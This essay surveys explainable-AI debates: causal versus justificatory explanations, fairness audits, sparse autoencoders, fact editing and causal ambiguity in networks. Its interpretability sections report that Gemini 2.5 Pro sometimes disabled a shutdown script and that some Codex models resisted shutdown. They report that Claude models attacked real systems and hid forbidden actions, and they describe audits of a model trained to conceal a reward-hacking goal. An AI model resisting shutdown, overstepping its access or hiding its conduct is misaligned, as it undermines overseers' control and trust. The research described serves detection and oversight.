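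Babic and colleagues then describe an extreme case. Of 100 patients, 50 are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health, and 50 are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health. The program gives the first 50 places to the White patients. Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this. They consider one possible defence, which is that the hospital assigned the places by tossing a coin.

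We can rule out that defence from the queue alone, because chance would put all the White patients first only about once in 10²⁹ tries. But we can't tell from the queue whether the program ranked people by race or by health. Each rule produces the same order, and we can only separate them by changing one entry in Tom's file and running the program again:

| Rule | First 50 places | If only Tom's recorded race changes | If only Tom's recorded health changes |
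|---|---|---|---|
| White patients first | All White | He rises to the top 51 | He stays in the bottom 50 |
| Sickest patients first | All White | He stays in the bottom 50 | He rises to the top 51 |

The difference affects whether the decision is justified. A hospital could defend putting the sickest patients first, even if younger and healthier patients would gain more years from a kidney, but it could not defend putting White patients first.

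### When an audit of outcomes would find a bad reason

Another example in the same paper is a simple, transparent program that allocates organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Babic and colleagues use it to show that understanding isn't enough for trust, since anyone who learned about the penalty would trust the program less. But people would trust it less because they had learned what it responds to. If the program were opaque, it would still apply the penalty, and the hospital could keep giving respectable reasons for each decision.

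A defender could reply that an audit of outcomes would expose the penalty, but that depends on how many patients it affects. Suppose that 40% of patients get a kidney within a year, but only 36% of those who drive red sports cars do. If there are 50 such drivers, we should expect 18 to get a kidney instead of 20. Chance alone often moves that figure by three or four, so the audit would probably miss the penalty. With 1,200 drivers, we should expect 432 instead of 480, and a standard statistical test would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

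Even then, someone would have to record the colour of patients' cars and think to compare the groups. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete data even on attributes such as race and sex. A list of the program's inputs would be more useful here, because a program that receives no information about cars can't penalise patients for the cars they drive.

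Outcome audits work better when the attribute is on record and the cases are closely matched. Suppose the program chooses 30 times between a Black patient and a White patient with equal need and prospects, and picks the White patient every time. The hospital could justify any one of these choices, since either patient was a good candidate. But a fair coin would produce the whole series only about once in a billion tries. The audit catches this pattern, which a review of each decision's reasons would miss.

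More data won't help if the attribute always accompanies a legitimate factor, as race accompanies health in Tom's queue. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, argue that fairness criteria based only on observed data have severe limits for similar reasons. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) illustrates the point with two methods of deciding who sees advertisements for software engineering jobs. The two methods differ in how sex affects the decision, but no criterion based on observed data can distinguish them.

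An auditor who can rerun the program is in a better position. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tests hiring software by setting an applicant's protected attributes, such as race and sex, to those of the advantaged group and scoring the applicant again. The method flags the decision if the result changes. It needs two runs per applicant and no access to the software's internals.

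Barach tested the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Reviewers who followed the method's ranking would find 55% of the harmed applicants by checking 5% of the decisions, whereas they would find 6% of them if they chose cases by group membership. "Harmed" here means that the rerun reversed a rejection, so the experiment shows that the method can direct reviewers to those cases, but not that it finds every unfair decision. Barach acknowledges that the method misses any stand-in for a protected attribute that the auditor hasn't listed. It would also miss the sports-car penalty, because an auditor wouldn't think to list the colour of a car.

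This suggests that a justification often needs some causal knowledge, but not much. The hospital has to know which facts about Tom affect his place, but it doesn't have to trace the calculation through the program. Babic and colleagues come close to accepting this in a later example. During a flu outbreak, a hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients turn out to be four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. They say that whether the policy is still justified may depend on why this happened. White patients might really be sicker, or the hospital's measure of sickness might miss more cases among Black patients. They also allow a justification to appeal to the process behind a decision, not only its outcome, and that requires knowing what the process was.

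### Do people have a claim to the actual reasons?

Zerilli agrees with Babic and colleagues that we don't need a full account of a model's workings to judge its decisions. But Zerilli also requires that the factors an explanation cites were "in fact operative", a condition that Babic and colleagues reject. Zerilli's test is whether we could use those factors to predict the same decision if events were replayed.

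Zerilli imagines a parole officer who secretly stands to benefit from a prisoner's release. The officer's beliefs about reoffending won't tell us what the officer will decide, and we won't understand the decisions until someone exposes the real motive. Zerilli thinks software is safer in this respect because it has no ulterior motives. But a model can learn to rely on a factor its users would reject, and this can have the same effect on the prisoner. In another of Zerilli's examples, a risk tool gives someone a high score because of their Hispanic heritage and a sibling's conviction for picketing. Knowing this would be enough for the person to challenge the decision, but a well-written set of other reasons for the score would make the challenge harder.

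Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*, argue on moral grounds for looking at how a decision came about. They hold that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about. These duties apply to both what decision-makers believe and how they act, and automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate them. On this view, a bank could wrong our loan applicant by the way it reached its decision, even if there were good reasons for refusing the loan.

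An applicant may need both good reasons for a decision and the actual reasons behind it, as well as other kinds of explanation. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four kinds. For our applicant, they would cover which inputs affected the score, why the bank's standard is just, how to correct or appeal the decision, and who approved it. Giving one of these doesn't remove the need for the others. Babic and colleagues don't think every output needs a justification. They consider justification most important for sensitive decisions about scarce resources, suggest that people could request it in less serious cases, and see no point in demanding it for each prediction of a high-speed trading program.

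### The standard we set for people

One objection is that human decision-makers rarely give their actual reasons either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and worry that people hold software to an unrealistically high standard. This double standard may come partly from overconfidence. Young (2022) reports that, according to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

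Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that giving a reason changes what people do next. If a recruiter rejects someone for lack of experience and then hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will complain, so the recruiter has an incentive to stick to the stated reason. The studies in which researchers secretly switched people's choices provide some support for this. Participants who had explained why they "chose" a face they had in fact rejected tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another study, people who had unknowingly defended the opposite of their own political view often still held the new view a week later.

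Software that explains a separate model does not change how that model makes later decisions. Suppose a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but the explanation cites age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The model will go on using ethnicity, and the explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. Peters knows of no study that has compared how well human and software explanations predict later decisions, so the size of the human advantage is unknown. That advantage also does little for the first person rejected. If the recruiter gave that person a false reason, they still have a false account of the decision, even if the recruiter sincerely applies the reason to everybody afterwards.

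We also do not always accept people's stated reasons. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (2020) describes the situation test, a controlled experiment that investigators in the United States have used to detect discrimination in recruitment. They study how employers' decisions depend on applicants' characteristics, whatever reasons the employers give. Rerunning a model with one entry changed is the same kind of test, but easier to do well because the auditor can keep everything else about the applicant identical. So although the comparison with humans is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a model's calculations, it gives little reason not to ask whether race affected the result.

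Some researchers want to build systems in which the good reasons are also the causes. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that must act on normative reasons and whose actions are justifiable if its reasoning is sound. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a related design in which stronger reasons can override weaker ones, and the record of how the system weighed them is the justification. In a kidney program built this way, the reasons in Tom's letter could be what determined his place. People would still have to decide which reasons to include and how to rank them, and Tom could still argue that they had chosen badly.

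## The view that the purpose decides

Some philosophers and many working researchers conclude that neither causal explanation nor correlational justification comes first. In their view, an account of a model is good if it serves the task at hand, and the task determines whether the account has to trace causes. For example, a kidney patient may want a good reason for his place in the queue, while the engineer who maintains the program needs to know what caused it to place him there.

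Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say which technical features would provide it. People often want it as a means to something else, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and treating the lack of it as the problem makes other solutions easy to miss. A bank that worries about discriminating against women could, without interpreting its model, collect better training data, compare the model's error rates for men and women, or ask staff to review borderline refusals.

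Pedeferri (2021), in a summary of *Against Interpretability*, agrees that the concepts need more precise analysis, but still values explainability, partly because it protects people's right to know how they are assessed. This is a problem for Krishnan's argument. If applicants are entitled to the actual reasons for a refusal, then knowing those reasons is one of the ends, and better training data won't achieve it.

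The alternatives can also depend on causal evidence. Comparing error rates, like looking at the order of Tom's kidney queue, may not show which factor the model responds to. Krishnan gives the bank a reason not to demand an interpretation, but the bank may still need to change entries and rerun the model.

Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* applies similar thinking to medicine, arguing that a model's opacity matters insofar as it may undermine two purposes: making sure the model works beyond the cases it was developed on, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. A heat map that reveals that a model relies on the label of one hospital's scanner helps with the first purpose, but the same kind of map could hinder the second if it persuades doctors to accept wrong diagnoses.

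### Simplified models and several kinds of understanding

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats understanding as the basic aim. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, who compared post hoc explanations to Newtonian physics, Fleisher argues that a partly false model can provide understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but this has little effect on the predicted pressure under ordinary conditions.

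Whether a simplification is harmless depends on the task. Suppose a bank approximates a 300-input model with a three-input one, and the two scores differ by less than 5 points for 999 applicants in 1,000. The three-input version will usually be good enough for an applicant who wants to know how to qualify, but a validator looking for a rare bug needs to know about the one applicant whom the approximation gets wrong. The bank also has to change the other 297 inputs and rerun the original model to check that they make little difference.

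In *ML Interpretability: Simple Isn't Easy*, Räz finds that models almost everyone calls interpretable are interpretable in different ways. In a linear model, each weight is the amount the output changes when one input rises by one unit, whatever the other inputs are. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so a reader can follow one applicant's path to the result. If an applicant asks what another $1,000 of income would do, the linear model's weight for income gives the answer. In the tree, the extra income can change the result only if it takes the applicant past a threshold, and often it doesn't.

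This is a pluralist view, in which no single property makes a model interpretable. It also weakens Krishnan's first argument. Räz holds that we can say clearly what interpretability means in each case, so the lack of one general definition is not a strong reason to abandon the word.

### Google DeepMind's change of aim

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks have reached a similar position for practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind said their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They were disappointed by how little progress that approach had made, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models carrying out long tasks. Their goal is to make sure that the arrival of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) goes well.

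The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which have objective results and stand in for goals that researchers can't yet work on directly. For example, nobody can test whether a method will find hidden goals in future systems, but researchers can train a current model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make you believe that you were closer to the real goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a badly chosen test but miss strategic deception.

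Researchers should also try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In an example from Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer when it learned that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation.

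The team read the written reasoning and formed a simpler hypothesis, that conflicting instructions had confused the model. They then added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over the maths. Gemini complied every time, so they stopped without examining its internal activity.

This is still a causal explanation, because the behaviour changed when the team changed the stated cause. It doesn't describe a mechanism, and it may not apply to other models. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

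### The verdict on sparse autoencoders

The team's change of aim owed much to its experience with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into components that people may be able to read. Let a be the list of numbers that one layer produces for one word. The autoencoder approximates it as

â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where b is a fixed baseline, each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f is the strength of that pattern for this word. There may be millions of patterns, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any one word. A common training method chooses the patterns by minimising

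‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many patterns at once, with λ setting the balance. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and give it a label, such as "mentions of Texas". (The features in the Claude 3.5 Haiku study came from a related tool.)

Google DeepMind's researchers spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activity with a given number of patterns. They now regard this as a mistake, because nobody knew how to interpret the remaining errors. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activity with an autoencoder's approximation usually made a language model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

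The usual score could hide this. Suppose a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, is 2.0 normally, 2.4 when the autoencoder's approximation replaces the layer's activity, and 10 when that activity is set to zero. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 95% of the loss that zeroing the layer added.

(10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.0) = 95%

of the performance. But a loss of 2.4 might be what a far weaker model would achieve.

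Proxy tasks gave clearer results, which mostly contradicted the team's prediction that a probe would cope better with unfamiliar data if it used a few readable features instead of the raw activity. In one test, probes had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes on the raw activity were nearly perfect, even on new kinds of prompts, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse on the new kinds.

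Other groups found much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 datasets under difficult conditions, such as few examples or many wrong labels. Probes using autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in a model's activity and for steering the model towards them. One simple detection method took the model's average activity on texts with the concept and subtracted the average on texts without it. This gave an AUC of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Autoencoder features chosen by their labels scored about 0.70. Choosing the features using labelled examples raised their score to about 0.91, so much of the problem lay in finding the right feature. For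 steering, on a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 and the autoencoder features scored under 0.2.

Another disappointing comparison came from steering, when Anthropic needed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising its safety tests. The method that worked best used a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

Google DeepMind still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers studying why models invent facts came across features that seemed to respond to the names of people and things a model knew about. They were not looking for such features, so they could not have built a dataset for them in advance. Google DeepMind thinks a purpose-built dataset usually works better when researchers already know what they want to study.

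### Does locating a cause tell you what to change?

Work on editing facts tests more directly whether causal knowledge is useful. In 2022, researchers developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers that matter most when a language model recalls a fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. They then edited weights in those layers to replace that fact with a different one.

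Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing had shown where to edit. They traced facts in GPT-J, an early language model with 28 layers, edited the same facts at different layers, and compared the results. Tracing gave no useful guidance about which layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. They also tried four variants of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. After accounting for the layer edited, the tracing results explained at most about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

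For example, suppose two layers each add a number to a model's answer, and an answer of 5 means Seattle. The first layer adds 5 and the second adds 0. If researchers scramble the words "Space Needle", the first layer also adds 0. Restoring the first layer's 5 brings back the right answer, but restoring the second layer's 0 changes nothing, so tracing correctly finds the fact in the first layer.

Suppose an editor wants the answer to be 8, which stands for Paris. The editor can change the first layer's 5 to 8, or make the second layer add 3 when the sentence mentions the Space Needle. Both edits work, although the second layer did not help store the original fact.

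Tracing measures the effect of restoring activity in a model, while editing depends on the effect of changing its weights. The result counts against assuming that any causal finding will be useful for any causal task, but not against the value of causal knowledge in general, because Hase and colleagues had to intervene on the weights to find out which edits worked.

### Blind audits for a hidden goal

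*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could discover a model's hidden goal. The researchers trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model did not reveal the goal when asked.

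Four teams who did not know the goal had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed.

This is good evidence that access helps, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, and that some of the successful solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A real model's training data may not contain such documents.

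In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Tools that examined internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that sent the models a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. A practitioner choosing an auditing tool therefore needs to know how much it improves the whole investigation.

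### Why a pragmatist still needs interventions

Measuring an improvement is itself a causal task. Suppose a company starts using a new monitoring tool, and the share of its AI agents' tasks that involve cheating falls from 8% to 2%. If the company switched to a newer model in the same week, the newer model may have caused the drop. To find out, the company could run the newer model on the same tasks with and without the tool. It can do this without knowing how the tool works, as long as it controls whether the tool is in use.

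Google DeepMind asks for the same kind of evidence when researchers claim to understand something, which means predicting what an intervention will do and then trying it. The features that seemed to recognise familiar names passed this test. Researchers added or removed them and made a model invent facts about things it didn't know, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions.

Interventions can also mislead. A pattern meant to represent one concept may contain traces of another, and steering with it may change the model's behaviour because of those traces. The team treats this as a confounder to check for, as a medical researcher would check that a drug's benefit did not come from another ingredient in the pill.

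### The case for full mechanisms

Researchers who want to reverse-engineer networks can accept all of this and still deny that short-term tasks are the best guide. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared reverse-engineering a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped it might let researchers anticipate safety problems in models not yet built. Researchers can test that hope only indirectly on current models.

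A commenter on Google DeepMind's announcement objects that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity. The commenter argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it. It calls reverse-engineering "one bet among several" but thinks too many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work. It also says the balance is hard to judge.

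Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that knowing the mechanism helps most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, a scheming model and an honest one may give identical answers in every test. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger instead of printing a few values and guessing.

Rare failures are another reason to look inside. If a model fails with probability p on each run, and n independent test runs show no failure, we can be 95% confident that p is below roughly

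3/n.

A million runs without a failure are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in a million. At that rate, a model that handles a billion requests a day could fail as many as 3,000 times a day.

Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hopes to improve on such testing. Researchers would watch for structure as it forms in a model during training and use it to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour. They would combine that estimate with a description of the likely inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, even if none had ever occurred in a test, and then train the model to lower that probability. If this worked, it would do something that a record of past performance can't, but Winer lists what researchers still need to develop.

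Researchers can already identify smaller mechanisms. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When researchers added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the drop to harm-detection and refusal features, which together made the model attend less to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

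The experiment shows that a proposed mechanism can pass a demanding test. A pragmatist could still question whether the researchers needed to find the mechanism, since a simple steering pattern made from harmful and harmless prompts might also have restored the accuracy. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

Networks may also be easier to read than researchers had assumed. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, discusses two posts in which the interpretability company Goodfire found that most neurons have only one main role. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If this holds widely, researchers may have less need for sparse autoencoders. But Bushnaq's warning that a small rise in loss can hide a considerable drop in ability applies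 here too. No one outside the leading companies knows whether the result extends to their unpublished designs.

### Anthropic's priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, long the best-known advocate of full mechanisms, has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

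Lindsey and Google DeepMind use tasks differently. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check, but not particularly helpful for guiding the research. Lindsey's group tends to explore a puzzling behaviour freely until it can explain it, and only then looks for something practical to test the explanation on.

The two teams also have different expectations of simple methods. Google DeepMind often starts by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey worries that this will work less well as models solve more problems without writing down their steps, which makes methods that inspect internal activity more urgent. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents need to know what led the model to act as it did, and they can't learn that from a good safety record or a respectable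 reason for the action.

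## Whether there is one causal account to find

Several accounts of what inside a model causes its behaviour may fit the evidence equally well. Defenders of the causal aim, such as Ayonrinde and Jaburi, want an explanation to match what is in the network, so at most one of two conflicting accounts can be right. Critics reply that if many accounts pass the same tests, a researcher who reports one must have picked it for some other reason, such as simplicity or usefulness. That reason can justify the choice, but it doesn't show that the network works that way.

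### Two units that do the same job

Suppose a network has two hidden units that both copy the input, a = x and b = x. Its output is 1 if a + b is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. We run it on x = 1 and switch units off by setting them to 0.

| Intervention | a | b | a + b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| do(a = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

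When either of two units can produce a model's output without the other, a researcher who switches off one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output depends entirely on the two of them.

The same problem arises when we identify the cause of a particular event (its "actual cause") by the legal "but-for" test, which requires that the event would not have happened without the cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard case in which the test fails. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but we still want to call Suzy's throw the cause.

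Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by applying the but-for test in altered circumstances. Under their 2001 and 2005 definitions, we can set other variables to values they did not actually have. If we set b to 0, switching off a changes the output, so a is a cause, and likewise b. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, we can hold other variables only at their actual values. With b held at 1, switching off a changes nothing, so a is not a cause by itself. The pair is the cause, and each unit is "part of a cause".

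The definitions differ on whether *a* caused the output, even though they match on every row of the table. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and hopes only to show that a definition is useful.

They are useful for telling a working part from an idle backup. Suppose b now switches on only when a is off, so that b = x(1 − a). When x = 1, a is 1 and b is 0. If we switch off a, b rises to 1 and the output stays the same. But if we also hold b at 0, its value in the normal run, the output falls to 0. Under all three definitions, a is then a cause and b is idle.

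The verdict also depends on which variables we include. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy, so Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective for this reason.

### Backup parts in language models

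Some parts of language models appear to back each other up. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 Small's attention heads, which move information between words. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer's effect increased to compensate. The paper asks which layer is responsible for the output, the one that normally has the effect or the one that makes up for its loss. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found this self-repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair varied a lot between prompts and was usually incomplete, though it sometimes overshot the original effect.

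Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on at all. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength λ of this signal, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a later part of the model was roughly

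own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are fixed numbers for that part. If γ is negative, the part works against the signal all the time.

Suppose the main neuron contributes 5λ to the correct verdict and a later neuron contributes 0.5 − 2λ, where λ is 1 normally and 0 when the signal is removed. The total is normally 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and it falls to 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 without the signal. The later neuron follows the same formula in both cases, though its rise from −1.5 to 0.5 can look like compensation. The main neuron's direct effect is 5 and its total effect is 3, so a researcher who reports either number needs to say which it is.

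Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to its strength, and 52 of those counteracted the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at other strengths with a typical error of 9% of the response's range. This favours a single causal account, because one equation describes each part before and after the intervention. However, Ahmad and colleagues chose parts whose outputs visibly concerned truth or falsity, and the equation holds only for λ between −1 and 1.

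### Counting the explanations that pass

A small network can show how different accounts fit the same behaviour. It has two inputs, p and q, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is on, a function called XOR. Its two hidden units are

h = p + q and k = max(0, p + q − 0.5),

and its output is 3h − 4k, where we count anything below 0.5 as 0 and anything above it as 1.

| Inputs on | h | k | Output |
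|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

One researcher says that h detects whether at least one input is on (OR) and k detects whether both are on (AND), so the output means "OR but not AND". Another says that k is the OR unit and h is the AND unit. Both readings fit every row, because each unit takes three values and we can set the cutoff between "off" and "on" in either of two places.

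Swapping activity between runs can distinguish the two accounts. We run the network with one input on, but set h to 0, its value when no inputs are on. The output should become 0 if h is the OR unit, but stay at 1 if h is the AND unit, which would already be off with only one input on. The network gives 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which counts as 0, so the first researcher is right about this swap, as well as all the others.

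Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether such methods always leave one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which was small enough to search exhaustively in two ways:

- *Starting from the parts*, they tried every sub-network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways of reading each one's neurons as logic gates, and found 535.8 on average, or about 45,500 in total.
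- *Starting from the algorithm*, they took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps under every swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

They repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2% did in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid sub-networks in its last few layers alone.

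The larger counts are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem. In the network with two copying units, a alone, b alone and the pair each count as a perfect sub-network. "a is enough" and "b is enough" are both true, and they conflict only if someone claims that each is the only mechanism. The first search also accepted readings without swapping any activity, so it would have accepted both researchers' accounts of h and k. The 159 matches are stronger evidence, because they passed the swaps and still placed the steps in different neurons or described different steps.

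Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would solve the problem, since it could mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give causal grounds for leaving any part out. A strict version of this rule would reject the explanation "a alone", because b makes a difference once a is off. They accept that large language models may behave differently from such small networks, but say that anyone who believes this has to show why.

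### Patching a combination of neurons

Researchers also look for concepts in directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons' activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warn that patching a direction can create an illusion. Their simplest example has three hidden units,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x,

and the output y = 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. Unit h₁ isn't connected to the output, h₂ is always 0, and h₃ seems to carry the input.

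Suppose we run the network on x = 1 but patch in the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run on x = 5. The sum becomes 5 while the difference h₁ − h₂ stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would be if the sum carried the input. But the patch works only by activating h₂, which no ordinary input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used an optimiser to find a direction in one layer's neurons that seemed to record which name came first. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching all the neurons in that layer slightly increased it. To check for an illusion, they removed the part of the direction that can't affect anything later in the model and patched what was left. The reduction fell to 13.5%. They also patched a direction in the running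 total to which every layer adds its output. This reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same removal.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the patch that shifted the model's preference by 46.7% changed its answer only 4.2% of the time, and they take this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of GPT-2 Small contribute to the answer, so a part that shifts the preference by about half is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

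Wu and colleagues also apply the check to h₃ in the small network and find that it removes 80% of the effect, so even the obvious explanation would count as an illusion. That figure depends on patching with a shortened direction. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires the full-length direction, which restores the whole effect for both h₃ and the suspicious sum. With either length, the check can't single out the sum as an illusion in this network.

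A deeper objection is that the small network has two correct descriptions. Let s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂. Then 2h₂ = s − d, and the output is

y = s − d + h₃ = x − x + x.

On this description, s and h₃ both carry the input and d cancels one of them. The two descriptions are the same equation in different variables, so no experiment on the network could show that one is right and the other wrong. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about their example, but reply that in a real language model the change of variables would have to mix activity from different components. They find it implausible that so many layers contain signals that exactly cancel.

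### Which parts to describe

If nothing favoured one set of variables over another, researchers could rewrite any network in this way. Neurons are better candidates than most alternatives, because a network usually applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and an arbitrary mixture of neurons would not preserve that structure. But neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) argued that they are not natural units for human understanding, citing one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such findings led researchers to sparse autoencoders, but the patterns an autoencoder finds depend on how researchers choose to train it.

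In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, and estimates that about 90% of these cases in one language model have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many neurons that seemed to mix jobs had extended one job during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

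Cammarata offers the 90% as a rough guide. It depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons instead. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages the neuron would respond to from random text with 95% accuracy. They also say that some neurons do have unrelated jobs.

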